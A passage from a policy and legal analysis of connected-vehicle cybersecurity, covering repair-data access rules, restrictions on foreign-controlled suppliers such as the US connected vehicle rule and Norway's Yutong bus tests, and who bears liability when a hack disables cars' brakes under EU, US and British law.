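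Garages may also have to wait for this access. Manufacturers must make pairing and reprogramming available to independent tool makers from 23 December 2026 for vehicle types first approved since July 2022, and from 23 June 2027 for those approved in roughly the two years before then. They have until 23 June 2028 for any operation that depends on a software update.

### Massachusetts and remote commands

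American law also began with the port. Massachusetts passed a repair law in 2012, and manufacturers soon agreed to follow much the same terms nationwide. But the law largely left out data that cars send over the mobile network, and repairers feared that diagnosis would move to that network.

In November 2020 about three-quarters of the state's voters approved a law to close the gap. From model year 2022, any car sold in the state with a telematics system had to have a standardised open platform that sends mechanical data directly to the owner's phone. With the owner's permission, an independent repairer could use the platform to read the data and send commands to the car's components for maintenance, diagnosis and repair.

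The manufacturers' association sued within weeks, arguing that federal safety and emissions law overrode the state law. Its objection to the timing was fair, because no such platform existed and model year 2022 cars could go on sale within months. Subaru and Kia responded by switching off connected services in new cars sold in Massachusetts, so some buyers lost remote functions without gaining access to repair data.

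In June 2023 NHTSA told manufacturers not to comply. It warned that an attacker could use open remote access to command steering, acceleration or braking in many cars at once. That August it accepted a compromise in which the platform would work only over a short-range connection such as Bluetooth, so repairers would have to be near the car. In February 2025 a federal judge ruled against the manufacturers, who appealed.

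### Does access weaken security?

Manufacturers have good reasons to worry about giving other companies access to vehicles. Thieves in Canada program new keys through the diagnostic port, and the Corvette and Bosch cases showed that a plug-in device can expose a car to remote attack. Each additional company with credentials is another that attackers can steal from or deceive. If an attack succeeds, the manufacturer has to answer for it under UN R155, even though it didn't choose the garage involved.

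Repairers reply that manufacturers and their dealers compete with them for the same work, so a manufacturer that controls access profits by refusing it. They point out that closed systems have security failures too. Subaru's flaw involved an employee account, Kia's involved a dealer website, and Volkswagen's leak did not involve independent repairers. In 2021 the FTC reviewed repair restrictions on products ranging from phones to cars and found "scant evidence" for the reasons manufacturers gave.

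Nobody appears to have compared attacks on cars with open access to attacks on similar cars with restricted access, so the evidence consists of individual cases. These suggest that the danger depends more on whether users can send commands, and from how far away, than on whether they are dealers. A garage that reads fault codes through a cable adds almost no risk, but a garage or dealer that can send commands to the brakes over the internet adds a great deal. NHTSA's objection was therefore a strong argument against remote commands, but it would be a poor one for locking the diagnostic port.

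The EU regulation mostly puts the right limits on the conditions manufacturers can set for access to vehicle data. Its fixed list of conditions applies only to access at the car. For remote access, the manufacturer may set other conditions if they are necessary and proportionate, and it must offer independent garages any remote diagnosis it gives its dealers. Keys and other anti-theft functions come under a separate scheme, in which an accredited body inspects the garage and its employees.

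A criminal could register a garage and buy insurance to qualify for access, and the manufacturer would have to rely on the tool maker to notice. A manufacturer that suspects misuse can temporarily block a tool, and the approval authority then has ten days to review the decision. If thousands of garages use that tool, they may all lose access to the brand's vehicles for those ten days because of one dishonest customer. The manufacturer should have to block the suspect garage first, and the whole tool only if the fault lies in the tool.

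Repairs that require a continuous connection also depend on the manufacturer staying in business. If it failed as Fisker did, nobody could pair a new brake unit with any of its cars, because no server would issue the credentials. The regulation requires the server to be available but doesn't appear to provide for a successor. Any source code and signing keys deposited in case of bankruptcy should therefore include the software that authorises repairs.

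## Deciding on suppliers under foreign control

Lawmakers who regulate access to vehicle data mostly guard against outsiders and trust the manufacturer to control access. Some governments no longer trust companies under a rival state's control to do this. Such companies can update cars or read their data, so the rival state could order them to disable the cars or hand over the data.

Ordinary security engineering gives little protection against a manufacturer that sends out a harmful update. A signature check keeps outsiders from installing software, but the manufacturer would sign a harmful update with the same key as any other, and the car would accept it. A laboratory could examine a car for months and find nothing wrong, and the manufacturer could change its software the next morning.

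Risk scoring doesn't help much in deciding whether to accept a supplier under foreign control. Under the attack-potential method in ISO/SAE 21434, staff who already hold the signing key need almost no time or equipment to mount an attack, so feasibility is high whether the manufacturer is German or Chinese. The difference is how likely each government is to order an attack, which is a political judgement that car engineers are no better at making than anyone else.

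Vehicles can be disabled remotely. In 2022, Russian troops took farm machines from a dealership in Melitopol, Ukraine, shipped them to Chechnya, and found that the machines had been locked remotely. But there seems to be no public case of a government ordering a manufacturer to disable vehicles abroad, so the argument for acting rests on what companies could do and what their governments could demand.

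### Two buses inside a mountain

The best public evidence comes from Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo. In 2025 it tested two electric buses inside a mountain, cut off from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL.

EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025) reports that Yutong could reach each of its buses over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, for diagnostics and software updates. That access included the system that manages the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop a bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection. According to Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025), Ruter also said nobody could drive the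 buses remotely.

Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports the company's explanation that the telematics unit has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking, and that remote updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. This doesn't fully address Ruter's finding, which concerned the battery and power supply, because a bus stops if it loses power. However, Ruter reported that it had found the access, not that anyone had used it to stop a bus.

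The comparison is weak evidence about whether a supplier's nationality affects the risk, because the VDL bus was older and couldn't receive over-the-air updates, while the other bus could. Sustainable Bus points out that a new Mercedes bus can also receive them. Movia, a Danish transport company, passed on the Norwegian advisers' view that the problem affects every vehicle with such electronics.

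Ruter kept its Yutong buses in service and tightened its purchasing rules. Because each bus had only one link between its critical functions and the outside world, Ruter could put a firewall there and delay incoming updates long enough to inspect them. The advisers thought these protections would become harder to apply as buses gain driver assistance and more integrated systems.

Elsewhere, operators have done without remote updates. *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (Lim, 2026) reports that Singapore's 20 Yutong buses have no over-the-air function and that authorised staff must update the country's public buses on site by cable. Canberra's operator never enabled the function, according to an answer to the ACT Legislative Assembly.

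Lim also reports that a British investigation agreed with Ruter that disabling the buses remotely was technically possible, but found no evidence of sabotage. In May 2026 the transport secretary told Parliament that workshops install the software on Yutong's buses in Britain and that the risk is managed, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). England has about 600 of these buses, 2% of all its buses. If they still have a mobile connection, the protection depends on everyone installing software only in workshops.

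Updating software by cable suits buses that return to a depot every night. For private cars, it would make repairs slow again, as they were in the Jeep recall. Owners would be more exposed to criminals as a result of a measure meant to protect them from a foreign government.

### The Commerce Department's rule

In January 2025, the U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its connected vehicle rule, which excludes suppliers by origin. BIS's *Connected Vehicles* explains that Chinese and Russian law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence and security services, so either government could force a manufacturer or supplier to turn over data or allow remote access to American vehicles.

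The rule covers whole vehicles from companies with a sufficient link to China or Russia, including foreign companies under Chinese or Russian ownership and control. It also covers ADS software from such companies, and their hardware and software that let a vehicle communicate with the outside, such as the telematics unit, no matter who builds the car. The limits on vehicles and software apply from model year 2027. Those on communication hardware apply from model year 2030, or from 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year.

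Software that existed before 17 March 2026 is exempt as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters it afterwards. This exemption fits the risk well, because Beijing can't order an American company to change the old code it now maintains. The exemption for firmware, software written to run a particular piece of hardware, fits the risk less well. A Chinese mobile modem running its maker's own firmware appears to remain legal until the hardware restrictions take effect, although it handles the data the car sends and receives.

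Before the first import or sale in each model year, a manufacturer whose covered software has any foreign involvement must send BIS a declaration of conformity. DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026) explains that the declaration is due at least 60 days ahead. In it, the manufacturer certifies that the software has no Chinese or Russian source and that the company has investigated its suppliers and holds supporting documents. BIS doesn't test the car, so the declaration's reliability, like that of supplier evidence under UN R155, depends heavily on how far down the supply chain the manufacturer can see.

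A company can get permission for a prohibited transaction in two ways. General authorisations are open to any company that meets their terms, and mostly cover minor cases such as temporary imports and up to 30 days of testing on public roads. For a specific authorisation, a company must submit an application with a threat assessment and proposed safeguards. BIS aims to decide within 90 days, and the company can't make the sale in the meantime.

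A general authorisation announced on 18 June 2026 goes further by creating an Approved Supplier Registry. A supplier asks BIS to clear particular products, and if BIS does, any manufacturer may use them without its own application. BIS can demand assurances or safeguards first and can remove a supplier "at its discretion at any time", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Updates Connected Vehicle Rule Authorizations*. A manufacturer that designs a car around a listed part could therefore lose the right to import it halfway through production, so it would be wise to keep an alternative supplier.

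The American rule covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) and does not apply to those already on the road. The weight limit excludes heavy trucks and city buses, including a new Yutong bus, the vehicle for which there is published test evidence. When BIS issued the rule, it planned a separate one for commercial vehicles, but none appears to have followed.

### Volvo and Polestar

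The Chinese group Geely controls both Volvo Cars and Polestar, so both needed a specific authorisation. Volvo Cars (2026) announced that it had received one in May 2026 after discussing its governance, technology and data security with US officials. On 25 June Polestar said that Commerce had refused it permission to sell cars from model year 2027 (Mannes and Shepardson, *US cranks up pressure on China EVs with Polestar ban*, Reuters). Polestar may still sell its existing stock and service its customers' cars. It said it would not appeal.

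*Polestar Tells Dealers It Still Doesn't Know Why It Was Banned* (Carscoops, 2026), which draws on a letter to dealers seen by the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Polestar 3 and the Volvo EX90 share their software and much of their hardware and are built on the same production line in South Carolina. The cars themselves therefore don't explain why the two companies were treated differently. In the letter, Polestar said officials had told it they were preparing to approve its application. The company had also been willing to discuss audits, outside security assessments, where it stored its data, and who could read them. In August it was still asking why it had been banned.

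This is Polestar's account, and Commerce has not published its own. There may be a good reason for treating Polestar and Volvo differently. For example, some Polestar 3s came from a factory in Chengdu, and officials may know something about the two companies' management that they can't disclose. The reason could also be commercial. Volvo has invested more than $1.3 billion in its South Carolina plant, while Polestar made only 6% of its sales in the United States in the first quarter of 2026. Transport Topics' *Chinese tech rule blocks future Polestar U.S. models* cites analysts who estimate that about $250 million of revenue is at risk in 2027, or 5% of group sales, so Polestar had less reason than most to fight the decision.

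If BIS doesn't publish its reason for a refusal, other companies can't learn which safeguards would satisfy it. BIS could keep the intelligence secret and still state whether it refused because of ownership, where engineers write the software, or who can access the backend. A company could then fix the problem or stop spending money on a hopeless application.

### The Connected Vehicle Security Act

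Senators Bernie Moreno, a Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 29 April 2026 to put the restrictions into statute and extend them. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 22 July, as Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026) reported.

The vote was unanimous, but the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, warned that the bill would struggle to become law unless its sponsors narrowed it. *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026) describes worries that it could catch European carmakers and raise costs for American makers of electric cars. The committee's version could ban a manufacturer's cars if Chinese entities together owned more than 15% of it. Mercedes-Benz is an example of the problem, because two Chinese investors, the carmaker BAIC and Geely's founder Li Shufu, have each held nearly 10% of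 its shares. Shareholders of that size can vote at the annual meeting, but they can't order an engineer to sign a software update. A test of who can direct the software would fit the risk better than an ownership threshold.

Moreno announced an agreement between the House and Senate sponsors on 2 December, and the House Select Committee on China did so the next day in *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). The House version, H.R. 8730, is on the House agenda for the week of 7 December with no fixed day, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026). House leaders may use a fast procedure that bars floor amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. As of 4 December, neither chamber had passed the bill.

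| | Commerce rule | Latest House text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countries | China and Russia | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Whole vehicles | From model year 2027, if the company has a sufficient link to a listed country | From 1 January 2027, including vehicles primarily designed or made in a listed country |
| Software | From model year 2027 | From model year 2027 |
| Hardware | Communication parts, from model year 2030 or 1 January 2029 | Communication parts and some battery electronics, from 1 January 2030 |
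| Duration | Until Commerce changes it | 15 years, then extensions of five years |

The House text would set the civil penalty at $1.5 million or five times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An illegal sale of 1,000 cars at $50,000 each could therefore cost $250 million. The 15-year limit is sensible because it would force a later government to show that the restrictions are still necessary. The starting date is less sensible because companies would have a few weeks to comply with the ban on vehicles if Congress passes the bill in December. Companies already following the Commerce rule would have less to change.

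### Security and trade protection

The sponsors argue for the bill on both security and economic grounds. A one-page summary from the Office of Senator Bernie Moreno (2026) begins with spying and the remote takeover of cars, then turns to cheap, subsidised Chinese vehicles. The bill as introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026), reverses that order, and its first finding is about jobs and industrial competitiveness. Representative John Moolenaar also mentioned unfair trade practices before data collection when he announced the agreement. Carworkers' unions and parts suppliers support the bill, and they would gain from it even if Chinese cars were perfectly secure.

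The security and trade arguments justify different laws. If the concern is that Beijing could order a software update, a law should cover heavy trucks and buses and address the connected vehicles already in use. It need not ban cars with no outside connection, however cheap. If the concern is subsidy, the usual remedy is a tariff, and the United States already charges 100% on Chinese electric cars. The ban on vehicles made in China fits the trade argument more easily. It has some security value, because someone could tamper with a car in the factory, but the risk is much smaller when an American company building cars there writes the software and holds the keys than when a Chinese company does.

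The security and trade motives for restricting foreign cars overlap on market share. A foreign government gains little from being able to disable 5,000 cars but a great deal from being able to disable 5 million. A country can't easily remove that many cars once they are on its roads, so its government might reasonably limit one rival state's share of the fleet before any attack. This argument supports a cap or an early restriction on companies that control their cars remotely, but it doesn't justify calling every cheap import a threat.

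Keeping security arguments separate from trade arguments also matters in negotiations. A president can give up a tariff in exchange for access to another market without making anyone less safe. If officials grant exemptions from security rules in exchange for trade concessions, manufacturers will conclude that lobbying is a better way to get an exemption than adding safeguards.

### Chinese and European measures

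China restricted foreign access to vehicle data before the United States did. Rules in force since October 2021 require companies to keep "important" automotive data in the country and pass a government security assessment before sending any abroad. Important data includes traffic flows that reveal economic activity, the operation of charging networks, and video of a vehicle's surroundings that shows faces or number plates. General data rules from 2024 also require an assessment before a company exports the ordinary personal data of more than a million people in a year. Tesla set up a data centre in China in 2021 to store its Chinese customers' data.

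The vehicle cybersecurity standard GB 44495-2024 adds a technical rule that cars may not send data directly abroad, except when users do so themselves, such as by visiting a foreign website. Since February 2025 manufacturers have also had to file over-the-air updates with the authorities before sending them. These rules apply to both Chinese and foreign brands. They protect the state as much as the driver, because Chinese agencies can demand data that must stay in China.

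The EU has no equivalent of the American rule, and type approval doesn't depend on who owns the manufacturer. The EU's 2020 recommendations on risky suppliers of 5G equipment left the decision to member states, which applied them unevenly. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act to let the EU designate high-risk suppliers and restrict their equipment in critical sectors. Press reports listed connected and automated vehicles among the areas concerned. The proposal can become law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree.

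Some countries have acted on their own. In February 2026, Poland's armed forces barred Chinese-made cars from military sites, an inexpensive measure aimed at the places where cameras and location data matter most. Lithuania passed a law in 2024 that blocks Chinese companies' remote access to larger solar, wind and battery installations. Owners may keep the Chinese equipment if they remove the manufacturer's control over it, much as Ruter did with its buses.

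### Bans compared with conditions on every supplier

A large advantage of banning suppliers by origin is that nobody has to find a hidden function or predict the next update. But a ban misses large risks from other suppliers. The companies behind the Jeep, Volkswagen and Subaru flaws were not Chinese or Russian, and criminals who steal an American manufacturer's signing key can do what a hostile government could order a supplier to do. Conditions that apply to every supplier would help against both dangers, though none would give complete protection.

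| Measure | If a government orders an attack on cars | If a government demands data | If criminals steal the keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban by origin | Prevents it in new cars from the listed countries | The same | No help |
| Second signature on updates | Stops obvious attacks, may miss hidden code | Little help | Strong help |
| Data stored and read only at home | No help | Strong help | Some help |
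| Source code review | May find hidden code | May find undeclared transfers | Helps find ordinary flaws |

With a second signature, a car would install an update only if both the manufacturer and an independent domestic body had signed it. The body might take 48 hours to install the update on test cars and check that it changes only what the manufacturer declared. An attacker could still hide code that does nothing until a certain date, but the body would keep a copy as evidence and could find the code when checking later updates. Urgent fixes would need a faster procedure.

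Storing data locally helps only if the supplier's staff abroad can't log in and read the data. Yutong keeps its European data on Amazon servers in Frankfurt, but that doesn't determine who can access them. A regulator should ask for a list of accounts with access before asking where the data are stored.

Source code review has had discouraging results in telecoms. In 2010 a British centre began examining the code of Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, under the supervision of a board that included intelligence officials. In 2019 the board said that it could give only limited assurance about the long-term risks, partly because the reviewers had trouble confirming that the code they read was the code running in the equipment. Britain decided the next year to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, after American sanctions cut the company off from some of its chip supply. A car manufacturer sends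 far more varied software to far more devices, so review makes sense for a few components, such as the telematics unit and the update system, but is impractical for the whole car.

A reasonable policy would first require independent control of software updates for every manufacturer, foreign or domestic, starting with buses and other public fleets, where a single operator can inspect updates as Ruter does. It would then exclude suppliers by origin only if they can send commands or software to many vehicles, a rival government can legally compel them, and they won't accept independent control of their updates. Accepting Polestar's offer of audits and outside assessments would have been a useful test of the last condition.

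Neither approach does much about cars already sold. The power to switch off a bankrupt manufacturer's remote functions would also help here. If an authority can cut a fleet off from its foreign backend within an hour and the cars still drive, an order to disable them through that backend would lose most of its effect. The authority should test the cutoff on a few cars every year, because a later update could remove it.

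## Assigning liability when an attack causes harm

Controls on suppliers, updates and remote access will sometimes fail, and the law has to decide who pays for the harm. Suppose a manufacturer has sold 40,000 cars of one model since early 2027. The telematics unit, which comes from a supplier, accepts commands it should reject, and nothing in the car stops those commands from reaching the brakes. The manufacturer learns of the flaw and sends out a fix in stages. Before it has finished, an attacker disables the brakes of 500 cars without the fix. The owners of 300 had ignored dashboard prompts to install it, and the manufacturer hadn't yet offered it to the other 200.

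Forty of the cars crash, killing three people and injuring 25, some of whom are pedestrians. The other 460 stop without hitting anything. The attacker owes compensation for all of this, but the police may never find the attacker, who is unlikely to have the money.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer must compensate people for death, injury, and damage to property or data that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It replaces a 1985 directive that did not clearly cover software supplied without a physical object. The new directive counts all software as a product. It also counts a digital service as a component if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions, so the backend that handles a car's remote commands counts as a component of the car.

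The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The text published in 2024 covered only products placed on the market after 9 December, and the old directive covers only those supplied before 9 December, so a car first supplied on that day would have come under neither. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026. Cars already on the road stay under the old rules, although an injured person could argue that a later software update is a new product.

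A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. Victims can't prove a defect just by showing that a better update exists. But they can argue that people are entitled to expect a car whose brakes a stranger can't disable, which seems hard to dispute.

A car manufacturer is liable for a flaw in a supplier's telematics unit because it put the unit in the car. The supplier is liable too, and a victim can claim the full amount from either. If the supplier is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the company that imported the unit.

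Under the Directive, the attacker's role in the crashes does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. The preamble gives the exploitation of a cybersecurity vulnerability as an example of a third party's act to which this rule applies.

### The owners who ignored the update

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product was sold. They can't use this defence if the defect is within their control and lies in software or in a lack of updates needed for safety. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. The 200 owners who were still waiting for the fix therefore have a strong claim.

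The 300 who ignored the prompts are in a weaker position, because a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. The preamble mentions people who negligently fail to install an update. A court would probably look at how clear the prompts were, since a message about "system improvements" doesn't tell anyone that the brakes are at risk.

The preamble also says that a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it. The manufacturer could rely on this sentence to avoid paying for those 300 cars. The better answer is that the software was already flawed when the cars were sold, so the victims don't need to argue that an update was missing. A pedestrian hit by one of these cars did nothing wrong, and the owner's neglect doesn't reduce the pedestrian's claim against the manufacturer.

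The definition of control creates a bad incentive at the end of a car's life. A manufacturer can't end its responsibility by announcing that support has stopped, because it may still be able to send updates. But if it loses that ability, for instance by dismantling the update servers, it can argue that it no longer has control. It would then still be liable for a flaw present at sale, but not for failing to respond to new threats.

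### Proving the defect

The victims have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once they show that their claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the car was defective.

A court also presumes a defect if the victim shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or a breach of a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Brake failure on 500 cars in one morning is an obvious malfunction, so the victims may not need to explain how the hack worked. If the evidence is too technical for them to prove their case, they only have to show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

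If an attacker disabled the brakes of one car and deleted the traces of the attack, the driver's family might not know they had a claim. Disclosure helps only if the manufacturer kept records of what happened in the car.

A court can order a company to produce its own risk assessments. An assessor who had rated this attack as low risk, by assuming that an attacker would need six months to find the flaw instead of one, would have to defend that estimate in front of the people the attack affected. This should make assessors more careful, but it could also make them less candid. The law firm Reed Smith warns in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that in many EU countries even advice from a company's own lawyers is not exempt from disclosure.

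### The limits of the Directive

A UN R155 approval would not protect the manufacturer. The Directive's compliance defence applies only if the defect is due to following a legal requirement, meaning that the law forced the manufacturer to build the car that way. UN R155 lets the manufacturer choose its security measures, so it almost certainly did not require the brakes to be left exposed.

Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The manufacturer can't use it here because it had already found the flaw. The defence would matter more if the attacker had found the flaw first, and the outcome could then depend on the country. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

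The Directive leaves out many losses. It doesn't cover the defective car itself, so the owners of the 40 wrecked cars must turn to their own insurance or the seller. It excludes property used only for work, such as a delivery van that one of the cars hits. The 460 owners who stopped safely get nothing for towing or lost time. The Directive covers the destruction and corruption of data but not their disclosure, so a leak like Volkswagen's would also fall outside it unless the leak caused a medically recognised illness. People affected by a leak can claim under the GDPR instead.

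Claims generally expire ten years after the individual car was placed on the market. The average car in the EU is older than that, so if the same attack hit a typical mix of cars, more than half of the victims might have no claim under the Directive. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, but an ordinary security fix is unlikely to count as one.

### Which countries are ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and many will be late. With less than four months left, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts and seven that had taken only initial steps. It knew of no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed a law in October that applies from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).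 In Austria, no bill had reached parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must implement the Directive by the same deadline, but the rest of the UK need not.

A directive doesn't bind private companies until a country puts it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, its courts will have to apply the old law, interpreting it in line with the new Directive as far as the old law's wording allows. An injured person could also sue the government for the delay, but that is a poor substitute for a claim against the manufacturer.

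### A criminal in the causal chain

In the United States, victims would sue under state law, usually claiming a defective design, negligence or both. Courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. A fix that existed before the crashes is good evidence of such a design. Courts generally exclude evidence of improvements made after an accident, so that companies aren't afraid to make them, but that rule doesn't cover earlier fixes.

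A deliberate crime can break the causal chain, so that the manufacturer isn't liable even if its design was poor. Courts are less likely to reach this conclusion if the crime was foreseeable, particularly if it is the danger the manufacturer should have guarded against.

The lawsuits over stolen Hyundais and Kias are the best available test of who is liable when an attack on a vehicle causes harm. In November 2023, a federal judge in California allowed several hundred insurers to pursue claims for more than $1 billion. He found they had sufficiently argued that the lack of anti-theft devices on 14.3 million cars made the thefts foreseeable, according to Claims Journal's *Hyundai, Kia Must Face Insurers’ Lawsuits over Vehicle Thefts* (2023).

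Cities sued to recover the public costs of the thefts. In *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to let negligence claims proceed. Under Wisconsin law, everyone owes a duty of care to people whom their acts could foreseeably harm. For Ohio, the majority relied on Cincinnati's lawsuit against gun manufacturers and held that the companies' duty concerned how they designed and sold their own cars, which was different from a duty to control thieves.

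The cities' success was limited. Earlier the same month, the trial judge had held that Ohio's product liability statute barred the Ohio cities' negligence claims, according to Law360's *In Re*, a running list of reports on the litigation. The Ninth Circuit asked the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, whether the companies owed the cities a duty under New York law, and the court agreed to consider the question in *City of Buffalo v Hyundai Motor Am., Inc* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged the court to reject any duty based only on foreseeability. In April 2026 the Chamber listed the case as settled (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), so the court has apparently not answered the question.

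The suits brought by families of people killed in crashes are the closest parallel to the brake attack. Kia argued that a thief's decision to drive dangerously was the sole cause of a crash. Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Must Confront Claims in Car Theft Casualty Lawsuits* (2025) reports that the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, revived two such suits in September 2025, again by two votes to one. One judge wrote that a jury could find that the companies should have known car theft was linked to accidents, because decades of data on that link had prompted the federal anti-theft standard.

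All of these rulings came before any trial, so they show only that such claims can reach a jury. Law360 reported in April 2026 that the first test trial of an insurer's claims against Hyundai was due in May.

The manufacturer in the example would find it harder to blame the criminal than Hyundai and Kia did, because a stolen car crashes when a thief chooses to drive it badly, whereas here the attacker did what the flaw allowed. The manufacturer also had a fix ready, so it can hardly deny that it foresaw an attack. Its best argument is that the 300 owners ignored the prompts. Most states would reduce an injured owner's compensation in proportion to their fault, and a few would refuse it entirely.

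### Federal standards as a shield

The dissenting judge in the Ninth Circuit would have dismissed the cities' negligence claims because of the federal anti-theft standard. That standard deliberately lets manufacturers choose how to prevent theft, and the Supreme Court has held that a state can't use its liability law to remove a choice that a federal standard was meant to protect. The California trial judge rejected the same argument in the insurers' case. According to Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Can't Escape Insurers' Claims Over Theft-Prone Cars*, he found that manufacturers' freedom to choose a device didn't block the claims, and that the insurers had adequately alleged that the companies fitted no anti-theft feature.

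Federal preemption isn't an issue for the brake attack today, because no federal vehicle cybersecurity standard seems to exist. If Congress or NHTSA wrote one that let manufacturers choose their defences, a manufacturer could argue that a victim who faults it for not separating the telematics unit from the brakes is trying to take away that choice. Federal vehicle law already provides that meeting a safety standard doesn't remove liability under state common law, but the Supreme Court has blocked some claims despite that provision. Any cybersecurity standard should therefore state that compliance leaves injured people's claims intact.

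### Owners whose cars nobody attacked

Another 39,500 owners have the same model, and the attack may have lowered its resale value. American courts have usually rejected claims by owners who have suffered no attack. In *Cahen v. Toyota*, filed in 2015, owners sued Toyota, Ford and General Motors, arguing that they had overpaid because their cars' internal networks were open to hacking. A federal court dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2017. The courts considered the risk speculative because nobody had hacked such cars outside controlled experiments, and they found that the owners hadn't adequately supported their claim that the cars were worth less.

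The owners in *Flynn v. FCA*, which concerned the Jeep flaw itself, had a stronger basis for their claim, but the Seventh Circuit ruled against them in 2022 after seven years of litigation. The only known hack was the researchers' demonstration. The owners' allegations were enough to start the case, but once FCA challenged those allegations, the owners needed evidence that they had overpaid, and they offered none.

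These decisions make sense if lawsuits are meant to compensate people, since FCA repaired nearly all the cars for free. They also mean that a manufacturer whose cars have a serious flaw faces no such lawsuit until somebody exploits the flaw.

The 39,500 owners could do better than the Jeep owners, because a real attack is much better evidence that the car has lost value. Hyundai and Kia owners obtained a class settlement of up to $145 million, which the Ninth Circuit upheld in January 2026. It covered more than 9 million vehicles, an average of at most about $16 each. *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement* (Clough, 2026) reports that two objectors complained that the settlement shortchanged owners whose cars had never been stolen.

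### Britain's insurer-pays rule

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an automated vehicle causes an accident in Great Britain while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victims, who don't have to prove a defect or anyone's fault. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Act covers death, injury and up to £1.2 million of property damage per accident, but not damage to the vehicle itself.

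This works well for victims of an attack. A pedestrian needs to know only which vehicle hit them. The insurer has to work out what went wrong, and it may have its own engineers and dozens of similar claims to draw on. The insurer also can't avoid a claim by excluding cyber attacks from the policy, because the Act allows only the exclusions it lists.

One permitted exclusion concerns safety-critical updates, defined as those without which the vehicle would be unsafe to use. A policy may exclude an insured person's own injuries if they resulted directly from not installing an update that the person knew, or should have known, was safety-critical. The insurer must still pay an injured pedestrian but can recover the money from the insured person if the policy allows it. An owner who ignored an update prompt, as most people do on their phones, could therefore owe several million pounds, which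 is a very harsh penalty. The government could avoid this by requiring self-driving to be disabled until the owner has installed the update.

The Act has a gap for attacks in which a hacker steers the vehicle. It counts a vehicle as driving itself only if no individual is controlling it, so an insurer could argue that the hacker is an individual in control. That argument wouldn't apply to an attack that only disables the brakes, because the software is still driving. Parliament should close the gap by stating that unauthorised control doesn't affect the insurer's duty.

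The 500 cars in the example have human drivers, so the Act wouldn't apply to them. Ordinary motor insurance covers an accident only if the driver is legally liable, and a driver whose brakes fail without warning has usually done nothing wrong. A pedestrian hit by a careful owner's car would have to sue the manufacturer. If the owner had ignored the update, a court might find the owner negligent and the motor insurer would then pay, which oddly leaves the pedestrian better off than if the owner had been careful.

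### Who pays in each system

The table adds to the example hypothetical losses of €2,000 for each owner of the 460 cars and €500 in resale value for each of the 39,500 other cars. The British column assumes that the cars were driving themselves.

| Loss | Amount | EU Directive | US state law | Britain's 2018 Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths and injuries | €16 million | Manufacturer or supplier | The same, if a jury agrees | The car's insurer |
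| Other people's cars and property | €1 million | The same, for property in private use | The same | The car's insurer |
| The 40 crashed cars | €1 million | Not covered | Usually warranty or the owner's insurance | Not covered |
| The 460 cars that stopped safely | €0.9 million | Not covered | Perhaps warranty or consumer law | Not covered |
| Resale value of the other 39,500 | €19.8 million | Not covered | Little, without evidence of the loss | Not covered |

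Under the Directive, the manufacturer and supplier together pay at most €17 million of a total of €38.7 million, or 44%. If this liability were its only loss, the manufacturer would spend too little on security, as in Gordon and Loeb's model. However, it would also pay for a recall, lose sales, and bear some of the fall in resale value through lower prices for new cars.

### What the supplier pays

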